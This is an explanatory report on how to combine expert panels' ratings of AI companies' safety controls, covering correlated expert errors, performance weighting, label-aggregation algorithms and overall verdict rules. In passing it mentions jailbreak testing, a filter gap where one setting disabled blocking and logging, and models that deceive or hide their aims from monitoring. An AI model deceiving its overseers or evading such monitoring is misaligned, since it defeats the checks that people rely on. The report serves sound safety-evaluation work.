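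Organisers can at least set the rule before they see any ratings, so that they aren't tempted to pick a cut-off that gives the answer they want. In one review of 100 Delphi studies, 88.9% had done this, but in three other reviews only 43–47% had.

A second condition can protect dissenters. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* required more than 80% of participants to agree and fewer than 10% to disagree strongly. On a panel of ten or fewer, one person is at least 10% of the panel, so any expert can veto by disagreeing strongly. A veto may be right for a control whose failure could be catastrophic, but it would also let one careless rater block every verdict.

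Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert panels whose questions later received definite answers and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Agreement can mislead partly because experts often make the same mistakes.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Suppose each of *n* experts gives an unbiased estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's error says nothing about another's, and if it is 1, they always err together. The variance of an average comes from the *n* individual variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between experts:

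variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

An average of *m* fully independent experts would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of experts:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Seven experts with *r* = 0.5 therefore count as 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 independent experts. As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1 ÷ *r* but never exceeds it.

| Experts on the panel | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
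|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) developed the analysis behind this formula. The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a guide for ordered categories. It requires the correlation between experts' errors rather than between their ratings, because ratings can also be similar when the experts are all accurate.

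Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If errors in rating AI controls had correlations as high as those in medicine, even a very large panel would be about as informative as 1.3 independent experts. The paper attributes such correlations to shared data, similar training and overlapping methods. In its model, an opinion is a weighted average of pieces of evidence plus some random error, so experts who rely on different evidence will still agree if that evidence is correlated, as several reports based on one company's statements would be.

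Raters of AI controls have all these things in common. They read the same system cards, many trained in the same few research communities, and some share an employer and therefore its incentives and inside information. A panel of any size that relied on the public record would have missed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filter, for example. The common evidence file recommended for elicitation removes misunderstandings, but it makes this problem worse by giving every expert the same errors.

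Researchers have measured the problem most directly in language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 sentence pairs, each already labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same ability. The same calculation for the human labellers gave 5.8 independent judges, so panels of people seem to be less uniform.

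*SynthAVE* (2026) also used language models as judges. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but all 21 judges together were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones and that changing the model family did not remove the shared errors.

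Adding a less accurate expert can therefore be better than adding one who tends to make the same errors as the first. Suppose one expert's ratings have an error variance of 1. Averaging them with the ratings of an equally accurate expert reduces the variance only to 0.9 if the two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging them instead with the ratings of an expert whose error variance is 1.5, but whose errors are independent, reduces it to 0.625. For AI controls, this less accurate expert might be a security tester from another industry who has examined the system directly.

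Real panels do not always follow the formula. Cooke found that having more experts improved how well a panel's stated probabilities matched the outcomes but increased its average percentage error. Dependence between experts worsened the match and reduced the error. Some of the experts' percentage errors were also enormous, and errors that large distort an average.

Nobody can calculate *r* for ratings of AI controls until the true effectiveness of enough controls is known. Organisers can still ask each expert which evidence they mainly based their rating on. If five experts rate a filter "adequate" and all cite the same paragraph of the company's system card, the panel has one source for that claim.

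## Giving some experts more weight than others

In a plain average, a rating from an expert who attacked a filter for a month counts the same as one from an expert who skimmed its system card. Organisers can instead use a *weighted mean*, giving each expert a weight so that the weights add up to 1. They multiply each rating by its expert's weight and add the results. Suppose Expert 4 in the worked example gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the others gets 0.1. The mean for weight security becomes 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × (3 + 3 + 1 + 0) = 3.1. The last row of the table shows the result if the organisers favour Expert 5 instead.

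| Weights | A. Weight security | B. Misuse safeguards | C. Detection of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 for Expert 4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 for Expert 5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The security of model weights is rated better than "adequate" if the organisers favour Expert 4, but barely better than "weak" if they favour Expert 5. A weighted median also depends on this choice, because when one expert has more than half of the weight, the median is that expert's rating. Organisers therefore need a good reason for the weights they choose.

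### Credentials, confidence, relevance and agreement

Studies usually use credentials only to decide whose ratings to include. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, for example, gave equal weight to everyone who met its entry rules and excluded everyone else. Finer distinctions between experts are harder to justify. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues examined 58 experts' forecasts of 13 monitoring results from the Great Barrier Reef. Some individuals beat their group's average, but neither credentials nor self-ratings predicted which ones.

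Organisers can also weight experts by how much they say they know. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, propose this for rating how well a company's security controls prevent attacks. Each expert estimates a control's effectiveness and rates their own expertise on a numbered scale, and the model uses that number as a multiplier. Shaffer and Voicu concede that this arithmetic is invalid for an ordinal scale and call it a practical compromise. Their model calculates the mean and the median with and without the expertise weights and uses the lowest of the four results, so the weights can lower a control's rating but never raise it.

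Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues studied people who forecast world events and gave a range around each probability. Among the 53 who answered at least 20 questions, those with narrower ranges were not significantly more accurate. Hanea and colleagues advise against weighting experts by self-ratings, peer ratings or citations.

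Relevance is a better reason to give an expert more weight, since a specialist in network security may know little about detecting misaligned behaviour. The AI Safety Index uses relevance in a crude way, because its reviewers grade only the domains closest to their expertise. But participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates require both deep knowledge of a field and a good understanding of AI development, and that very few experts have both. If a panel has only one such person, weighting by relevance could let that person decide the verdict.

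Weighting experts by their agreement with the rest of the panel is easiest, because it requires no outside information, but it would penalise Experts 4 and 5 for their ratings of model-weight security, although one of them may be right. It is safer to check whether each expert's own answers are consistent. In SaferAI's cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues found that one expert had given the same estimate for every benchmark task linked to a risk factor, although a model that can solve harder tasks should help attackers more. Another expert seems to have overlooked the baseline figure. Organisers can ask such experts to review their answers before considering whether to reduce anyone's weight.

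### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts by measured accuracy is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Experts answer the questions that the organisers care about, along with *calibration questions* from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a calibration question from a study of food-borne illness. Inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016 and found 200 positive, and 48 experts estimated the number of positives.

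Experts should not know such an answer, but they should be able to give a sensible range. They state the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of what they believe. An expert who answers 50, 150 and 600 is claiming a 5% chance that the true number is below 50, a 45% chance that it is between 50 and 150, a 45% chance that it is between 150 and 600, and a 5% chance that it is above 600.

Over many questions, the shares of true answers in these four intervals should be close to 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The *statistical accuracy* score tests whether they are. With *s* for the observed shares, *p* for the expected shares and *N* for the number of questions:

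divergence = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

test statistic = 2 × N × divergence

The score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles are correct would get a test statistic at least this large by chance. Organisers calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and two true answers fall below the expert's 5th percentile, three in each of the two middle intervals, and two above the 95th percentile. Four answers are then outside the expert's 5th to 95th percentile range, when one was expected. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Each outer interval contributes 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.277 to the divergence and each middle one contributes 0.3 × ln(2/3) = −0.122, for a total of 0.311. The test statistic is 20 × 0.311 = 6.22, and the score is about 0.10, which means that an expert with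 correct percentiles would do at least this badly about one time in ten.

An expert could get a good score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information* score, which rewards concentrated answers. For each question, the organisers take a range that covers all the experts' answers and the true one, with a margin at each end. If the four intervals take up shares r₁ to r₄ of this range, then:

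information = 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₄)

On a range from 0 to 100%, answers of 30%, 50% and 70% score 0.55, while answers of 40%, 50% and 60% score 1.15. The organisers average this score over all the calibration questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the expert's statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. These are the weights of three invented experts when no cut-off is applied.

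| | True answers in each interval | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert F | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 79% |
| Expert G | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Expert H | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

Expert F has the highest accuracy score possible with ten questions, since a perfect score would require half an answer to fall in each outer interval. Expert H is twice as informative as F but gets almost no weight, because accuracy scores vary far more than information scores. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's across 33 studies.

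The organisers then average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. They usually choose the cut-off by trying every possible value and keeping the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. According to *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), a cut-off also means that, with enough questions, experts get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

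Most experts do badly on this test. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in older studies had accuracy scores below 0.05. The method can therefore give nearly all the weight to an expert who scored badly but better than the rest of the panel. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes a panel on political violence in which one expert received 98.2% of the weight, although all 15 scored experts had accuracy scores below 0.001.

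The score can also penalise very good guesses. The model counts a true answer that equals the expert's 50th percentile as falling in the second interval. Hemming and colleagues point out that an expert who guessed nine of ten answers exactly could therefore fail the test. If the tenth answer fell below the 5th percentile, the accuracy score would be about 0.003. This is very unlikely, but it shows that the model scores how well experts describe their uncertainty and does not directly reward a good best guess.

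### Scoring answers in categories

A rating such as "adequate" has no 5th percentile, so organisers need a different way to score experts who rate in categories. Hanea and Nane describe a version of the classical model for such questions. It uses a different test of accuracy, measures information by how unevenly the expert spreads probability among the categories, and needs many more calibration questions. Few studies have used it, and the model's standard software does not include it. Organisers should not mix category and percentile questions in one score.

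The categorical version groups questions by the probability the expert gave. If an expert gives 20 filters an 80% chance of passing a test, about 16 should pass. An expert who answers ten questions using five probabilities averages two questions per group, which is too few to show whether those probabilities are accurate.

The *Brier score* is simpler. For each category, it takes the difference between the expert's probability and the outcome (1 for the correct category, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the results. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst scores 2. In the earlier example, Expert X gave "partial" 80% and its two neighbours 10% each, while Expert Y spread the probability over all five categories. If the control turns out to be partial, X scores 0.06 and Y 0.615. If it turns out to be absent, Y's more cautious answer scores better, at 0.815 against X's 1.66.

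The Brier score ignores the order of the categories. If a control is absent, an expert who was certain it was weak and one who was certain it was strong both score 2. The *ranked probability score* accounts for the order by comparing cumulative probabilities (the chance of "weak or worse", "partial or worse" and so on), so it gives the first expert 1 and the second 4.

No weighting formula can make up for having too few questions. Suppose one rater picks the correct category 80% of the time and another 60% of the time. On ten questions, the worse rater has a 22% chance of doing at least as well as the better one. On 40 questions, the chance is about 3%. Organisers can get more information from each question by asking for a number that the category is based on, such as how many hours testers will need to break a filter. They can then use the classical model in its usual form.

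### How much performance weights help

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies conducted between 2006 and early 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in all but one study. But the comparison favours performance weights because it was in-sample, meaning that the same questions were used both to set the weights and to score the result.

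The best test would use the questions the organisers cared about, but the answers to those seldom become known. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with about 80% of each study's calibration questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights now scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage in the combined score shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4, and it varied widely. Performance weights scored more than seven times as high as equal weights in one study and less than half as high in another.

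Out of sample, performance weights gave much narrower ranges than equal weights, with about twice the information, but those ranges were somewhat less reliable, with only about 75% of the statistical accuracy. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies and found the same pattern, with performance weights ahead in 42.

Earlier tests had mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke, one found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another found no significant difference across 40 studies. Those tests removed one calibration question at a time and predicted its answer from the others, and Cooke argues that this is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another thinks 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight.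 If the tester removes one toss that landed tails, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, and the weighted forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. The tester then scores that forecast against the removed toss.

Differences in accuracy between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel, which should make little difference if a good score is only luck. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could explain. This supports measuring performance, but doing so may improve a single best guess only slightly. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times that of averaging their full distributions equally, and 1.65 times that of averaging them with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from using the full distributions, and the weights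 reduced the error by only about another 12%.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both validation papers, so results from other researchers matter. In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues found a modest benefit. Across eight groups, the median combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 and 0.60 with the two optimised versions of performance weights. The improvement came from narrower ranges, since statistical accuracy barely changed. The comparison was in-sample, and Hemming and colleagues stress that improvement is not guaranteed in other cases. When Hanea and colleagues applied the categorical version of Cooke's method to forecasts of world events, it did slightly better than equal weights, but the difference was not statistically significant.

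*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) proposes a rival to the classical model and compares it with other methods on 45 studies, using a different score. The new method has a 99.9% probability of beating equal weights but only a 66% probability of beating the classical model, so the results give the classical model some support.

The benefit of weighting may also depend on leaving out the optimised cut-off. In Calleo's simulations, weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights. Weights with an optimised cut-off reduced it little or not at all, because one or two experts received almost all the weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) similarly found that, when panels of AI judges were tested on a limited number of known answers, correcting the whole panel's probabilities usually worked better than dropping the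 least accurate judges.

Performance weights without a cut-off seem the better choice for AI controls. Someone deciding whether a safeguard is adequate needs to know how badly it might fail, and a method that produces narrower but less reliable ranges could hide this. Narrow ranges are useful to someone who must plan around a single figure.

### Weights without known answers

If organisers knew how accurate each rater was, they could calculate ideal weights for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a control is adequate. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first and a rater is right with probability *p* whichever is true. That rater's "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by p ÷ (1 − p). If the raters' errors are independent, their factors multiply, so their logarithms add up:

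weight of a rater = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5 = 0.41, and five of them together get 2.03. One very good rater should therefore narrowly outweigh five mediocre ones who disagree. The odds are 9 to 7.6 in the good rater's favor, which is a 54% chance of being right. If a sixth mediocre rater also disagreed, the six should outweigh the good rater.

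This rule fails when raters share errors. Suppose five raters who are each right 80% of the time all rely on one source and so make the same errors. The rule gives them a total weight of 6.93, enough to outvote an independent rater who is right 99% of the time and has a weight of 4.60. Together, the five should get only one rater's weight, 1.39.

Organisers rarely know how accurate their raters are, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate their accuracy from the ratings alone. They had medical records in mind, where several clinicians may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

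1. Guess the correct category for each control, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how often each rater chooses each category when a given category is correct. The resulting table is the rater's *confusion matrix*.
3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each category for each control. For category *k*, the probability is proportional to πₖ × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θₙ. Here πₖ is how common the category is, and each θ is the chance that a particular rater would give the rating they gave if *k* were correct.
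4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the results stop changing.

The method can correct for a rater's consistent habits. If a rater says "adequate" whenever the others agree on "partial", the algorithm learns to treat that rater's "adequate" as "partial". But it needs a lot of data. *DAiSEE* (2016) used it on four-level ratings of how bored or engaged viewers looked in more than 9,000 video clips. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the method must estimate NK(K − 1) error rates for N raters and K categories. With the five experts and five categories in the worked example, it would have to estimate 100 error rates from 15 ratings.

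Reducing the scale to two categories, "adequate or better" and "less than adequate", does not fix the problem in the example. Each objective received a rating of at least adequate from three of the five experts, so the majority vote classes all three objectives as adequate. In Step 2, Expert 4 therefore counts as always right, Experts 1, 2 and 3 as right two times out of three, and Expert 5 as always wrong. Step 3 changes nothing, and the algorithm stops. The result would be the same if Expert 5 were the only one who knew about a gap in the company's controls.

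A larger dataset does not solve this problem if most raters share a source. On a panel of six, for example, five raters might always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, while the sixth works independently and is right 90% of the time. The majority vote always matches the five, so the algorithm's estimate of their accuracy starts at 100% and stays there. The sixth rater agrees with them only when both are right (54% of cases) or both are wrong (4%), so the algorithm estimates that the sixth, who is the most accurate, is right only 58% of the time.

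The cause is the assumption, explicit in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), that raters' errors are independent of one another once the correct category is fixed. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which tests language models on checking financial statements, cites a finding that correlated errors can change which answer is best supported. Newer methods try to estimate the dependence between raters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models it between pairs of judges. *JABER* (2026) considers two explanations for agreement, that the answer is right or that the judges share a bias, and updates both as new judgments arrive.

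*Rater severity models* correct only for some experts grading more harshly than others. The simplest version treats each rating as the control's quality minus the rater's severity, plus random error. In the worked example, Expert 4's average is 3.7, Expert 5's is 1.0 and everyone else's is 2.3. When every expert rates every objective, correcting for severity doesn't change any objective's average, because each expert's severity affects all the objectives equally.

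The correction helps when experts rate different objectives. Without Expert 5's rating, the average for weight security was 2.75 instead of 2.2. On the other two objectives, Expert 5 is about 1.1 points below the rest of the panel, so the model predicts a rating of about 1.6 for weight security. Including that prediction lowers the average to 2.5, which removes some of the advantage a company gets when the harshest expert doesn't rate it. More elaborate versions, such as the many-facet Rasch model, estimate the distances between rating categories instead of assuming they are equal.

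Severity models also reinforce errors that most of the panel shares, because they measure each expert's severity against the panel's average. If most of a panel is too lenient, the one accurate expert looks severe, and the model raises that expert's ratings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a related model, GLAD, which also learns only from agreement among raters. GLAD estimates both a rater's ability and the difficulty of each item, so a mistake on a hard item lowers the rater's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one.

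A few known answers can make a large difference. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started the Dawid–Skene algorithm with 400 labels from people instead of a majority vote between its two AI classifiers. For the six raters above, known answers for 40 controls would show that the five are each right about 24 times and the sixth about 36 times.

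### Calibration questions for AI controls

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls calibration against known answers a key unresolved challenge for expert estimates of AI risk, and notes that forecasting benchmarks do not yet cover the most important technical questions. Murray and colleagues report that SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises, but did so to help them think in probabilities.

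Hanea and Nane rank predictions above calibration questions about the past, whose answers experts may have seen, and questions from the same field above those from a neighbouring one. Questions about the results of forthcoming safeguard tests are both predictions and from the same field. For example, organisers could have asked experts for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the time that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, before the institute published the figure. Organisers could write similar questions for all three objectives in the worked example.

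| Objective | Possible calibration question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A. Weight security | How many days will a hired attack team need to copy a decoy file from the servers that hold the weights? | The team may be much less capable than a government's hackers |
| B. Misuse safeguards | How many hours will outside testers need to find a universal jailbreak in the next model? | The answer depends partly on who the testers are |
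| C. Detection of misaligned behaviour | What percentage of deliberately planted misbehaviour will the monitoring system flag? | Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones |

Such questions may be easier to find for AI than for ecology. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would be known within three to six months, while AI developers often release several models a year and test each one. Getting the results is harder, because a developer could withhold embarrassing ones unless it promised to share them before knowing what they were. The developer's own staff could not take part, since they might already know the answer.

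Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions, but 15 questions about one round of tests would give much less information than 15 independent ones. If somebody discovers a new kind of jailbreak shortly before the tests, that one surprise will make every filter fail sooner than expected and every expert look overconfident. In three panels on conflict and economics, Calleo found that 18 to 21 related questions gave only as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones. In his simulations, up to 68% of well-calibrated experts failed a test because of such dependence, when only 5% should have failed. Organisers should therefore spread the questions over different companies, kinds of attack and dates.

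Good tests also reduce the need for weights. Shaffer and Voicu treat the experts' combined opinion as a starting point and update it with test results. Suppose the panel's view that a filter stops 60% of attacks counts as much as seeing it stop 6 out of 10. If testers then try 50 attacks and the filter stops 45, the new estimate is (6 + 45) ÷ (10 + 50) = 85%, and the experts' individual weights hardly affect it. Records from normal use are less reliable than tests because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. If a filter catches 70% of attacks and leaves no record of the rest, its logs will look almost perfect, and the experts' doubts are then a useful correction.

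Weights matter most for controls that nobody can test well, but calibration questions are hardest to write for those same controls. An expert may predict jailbreak times accurately and still not know whether a monitoring system would catch a capable model that was hiding its aims. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who did better on one kind of estimate tended to do worse on another. Organisers could use performance weights for misuse safeguards, where experts' predictions can be scored, and keep equal weights for controls that detect misaligned behaviour until there are enough planted tests to score predictions about those too.

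## From ratings of single objectives to an overall verdict

Once a panel has settled on a rating for each control objective, someone still has to decide whether the controls as a whole are adequate. The usual method is to take another weighted average, this time across objectives.

In the worked example, the mean ratings of 2.2, 2.6 and 2.2 give an overall rating of 2.33 with equal weights, which is between "partial" and "adequate". Other weights would make little difference, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest ratings. When the ratings are further apart, the choice of weights can determine the verdict.

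### What a weight refers to

Weights determine how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes that people often make in setting these trade-offs. SaferAI set the weights of its criteria by judged importance. Experts who are asked how important an objective is need to know how much improvement is at stake, because "importance" alone is too vague to produce a weight.

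Suppose organisers compare two companies. On each objective, they give the better company 100 points and the worse one 0. An expert says that the security of model weights is twice as important as misuse safeguards, so the organisers count security for 67% of the overall score and safeguards for 33%.

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from theft of the weights | 0.2% | 0.4% |
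| Yearly risk from misuse | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Total yearly risk | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Score with importance weights | 67 | 33 |
| Score with swing weights | 14 | 86 |

Company X scores better under the importance weights, although it is more than twice as dangerous. The expert may be right that theft is the more serious threat in general, but the two companies hardly differ on it. *Swing weighting* avoids this error by basing the weights on the actual range of each objective. The expert imagines a company at the worst level on both objectives and judges how valuable it would be to move each one to its best level. Here, that change reduces risk by 1.2 percentage points for misuse and 0.2 for theft, so misuse should get 86% of the weight and theft 14%.

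Experts do not seem to make this adjustment unprompted. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people who stated importance weights directly did not change them with the range, although a wider range should mean a larger weight. Organisers should therefore print the worst and best levels beside the question, and ask it again when the set of companies changes, because the range may change too.

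### Averages and minimum rules

Even with well-chosen weights, a company can offset a failure on one dimension with strength on others. SaferAI's scheme weights four dimensions equally, so a company that identified, analysed and governed its risks perfectly would score 75% without committing to a single safeguard. No real company comes close to this, but in a milder case, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI and NVIDIA the same overall score of 16%, although xAI scored 5% on risk treatment and NVIDIA 14%.

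Organisers can instead take the lowest rating as the verdict or require a minimum on every objective. The rules give different results for these three invented sets of ratings on the 0 to 4 scale.

| Ratings on four objectives | Average | Lowest rating | At least "adequate" (3) on each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3.0 | 0 | No |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 4, 2 | 3.5 | 2 | No |

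Organisers can take the lowest rating or set minimum requirements without knowing how far apart the categories are, but taking the lowest rating assumes that "partial" is equally bad for every objective. Minimum requirements are more flexible, since organisers can demand "strong" for one objective and accept "partial" for another. If they also want a ranking, they can average the ratings of the companies that pass.

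The drawback of both is that one mistaken rating can cause a good company to fail, and the risk grows with the number of objectives. If ten objectives are all adequate and each has an independent 5% chance of being rated too low, the chance that at least one is rated too low is about 40%. A panel that uses a minimum rule should therefore check any failing rating before it announces the verdict.

### Chains and layers

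The right rule depends on how the controls work together. If two objectives guard separate routes to harm and the risks are small, those risks roughly add up:

residual risk = inherent risk₁ × (1 − effectiveness₁) + inherent risk₂ × (1 − effectiveness₂)

In this case, a weighted average of effectiveness is correct if each weight is proportional to the inherent risk on its route. A strong control on a major route can then offset a weak one on a minor route.

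Other controls work in sequence, and every step must work. Suppose a monitoring system flags 90% of misaligned behaviour, staff read 90% of the flags, and they act on 90% of the problems they confirm. Together, the three steps stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the misbehaviour. If staff never act, the steps stop none of it, yet their average is still 60%. A weighted average cannot represent this dependence. Morton and Fasolo explain in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA* that adding up scores rules out any interaction between criteria, and they call criteria that are not truly independent a serious trap for the unwary analyst.

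Layered controls differ from a chain because only one of them has to work. If a filter misses an attack, account monitoring may still catch it. This approach is known as *defence in depth*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the probability that an attack gets through as the product of the layers' miss rates, assuming the layers fail independently. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss 1%. Using the lowest rating as the overall verdict would be too harsh for layered controls, since a poor layer behind a good one does no harm.

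The chance that every safety layer fails at once depends on whether the failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the layers add nothing.

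Real layers are likely to be somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of attacks exploit something that all the layers share, such as an administrator's password, and get past every one of them. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks in total, and its other misses are independent. With *c* for the share of attacks that defeat everything, *m* for each layer's miss rate and *n* for the number of layers:

overall miss rate = c + (1 − c) × [(m − c) ÷ (1 − c)]ⁿ

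| Layers | Independent failures | 2% of attacks defeat every layer | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% | 10% |

Layers beyond the third add almost no protection, and the company would do better to protect the password. The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filter also had a common cause, because the same setting turned off both the blocking and the logging. An expert who rated the filter and the log separately could have called both "adequate" and counted the log as a backup.

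Dung and Mai examined whether seven methods of *alignment*, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, could fail for the same reasons. They judged whether each method could fail under each of seven conditions. Three inexpensive methods (training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one) could all fail under the same five conditions. For example, a model might learn to deceive early in training, or checking an answer might be about as hard as producing it.

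A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only weakness Dung and Mai assign to both is that a model may generalize from its training in dangerous ways. Their analysis is theoretical and, by their own account, exploratory. It also doesn't show how strongly the methods' failures are correlated, because two methods can be vulnerable to the same condition without failing in the same cases.

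A panel can estimate the overlap by judging how likely the monitoring is to miss an attack that has already got past the filter. If the filter misses 10% of attacks and the monitoring misses half of those, 5% get through, even if the monitoring misses only 10% of attacks in general. Multiplying the filter's miss rate by this conditional miss rate doesn't require assuming that the two controls fail independently. Testers can check the conditional rate by trying only attacks that have already beaten the filter.

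### When every part passes and the whole fails

Suppose the company's controls are adequate overall only if they are adequate for each of the three objectives in the worked example. Counting each rating of "adequate" or "strong" as a yes gives the following votes.

| | A. Weight security | B. Misuse safeguards | C. Detection of misaligned behaviour | All three adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
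| Expert 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 5 | No | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Three of the five experts find each objective adequate, but only Expert 4 finds all three adequate. The company therefore passes if the panel votes on each objective and derives the overall verdict from the results, but fails by four votes to one if the panel votes directly on the overall verdict. This conflict is called the *discursive dilemma*. If the panel had only Experts 1, 2 and 3, each objective would pass by two votes to one even though every expert would vote to fail the company overall.

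The lowest-rating rule has the same problem. The median for each objective is "adequate", so the lowest median is "adequate". But if the organisers first take each expert's lowest rating (1, 1, 1, 3 and 0) and then find the median, the verdict is "weak". The average is 2.33 whether they average across experts or across objectives first, so organisers who only average will never notice the conflict.

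List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, gives all members equal influence and treats all questions the same way, it cannot guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and logically consistent.

A panel therefore has to give something up. It could let its chair decide, but then it no longer treats members equally, or it could hope that discussion aligns the experts' views. Majority votes are consistent if an odd number of experts can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. No such row exists here, because Experts 1, 2 and 3 each doubt a different objective.

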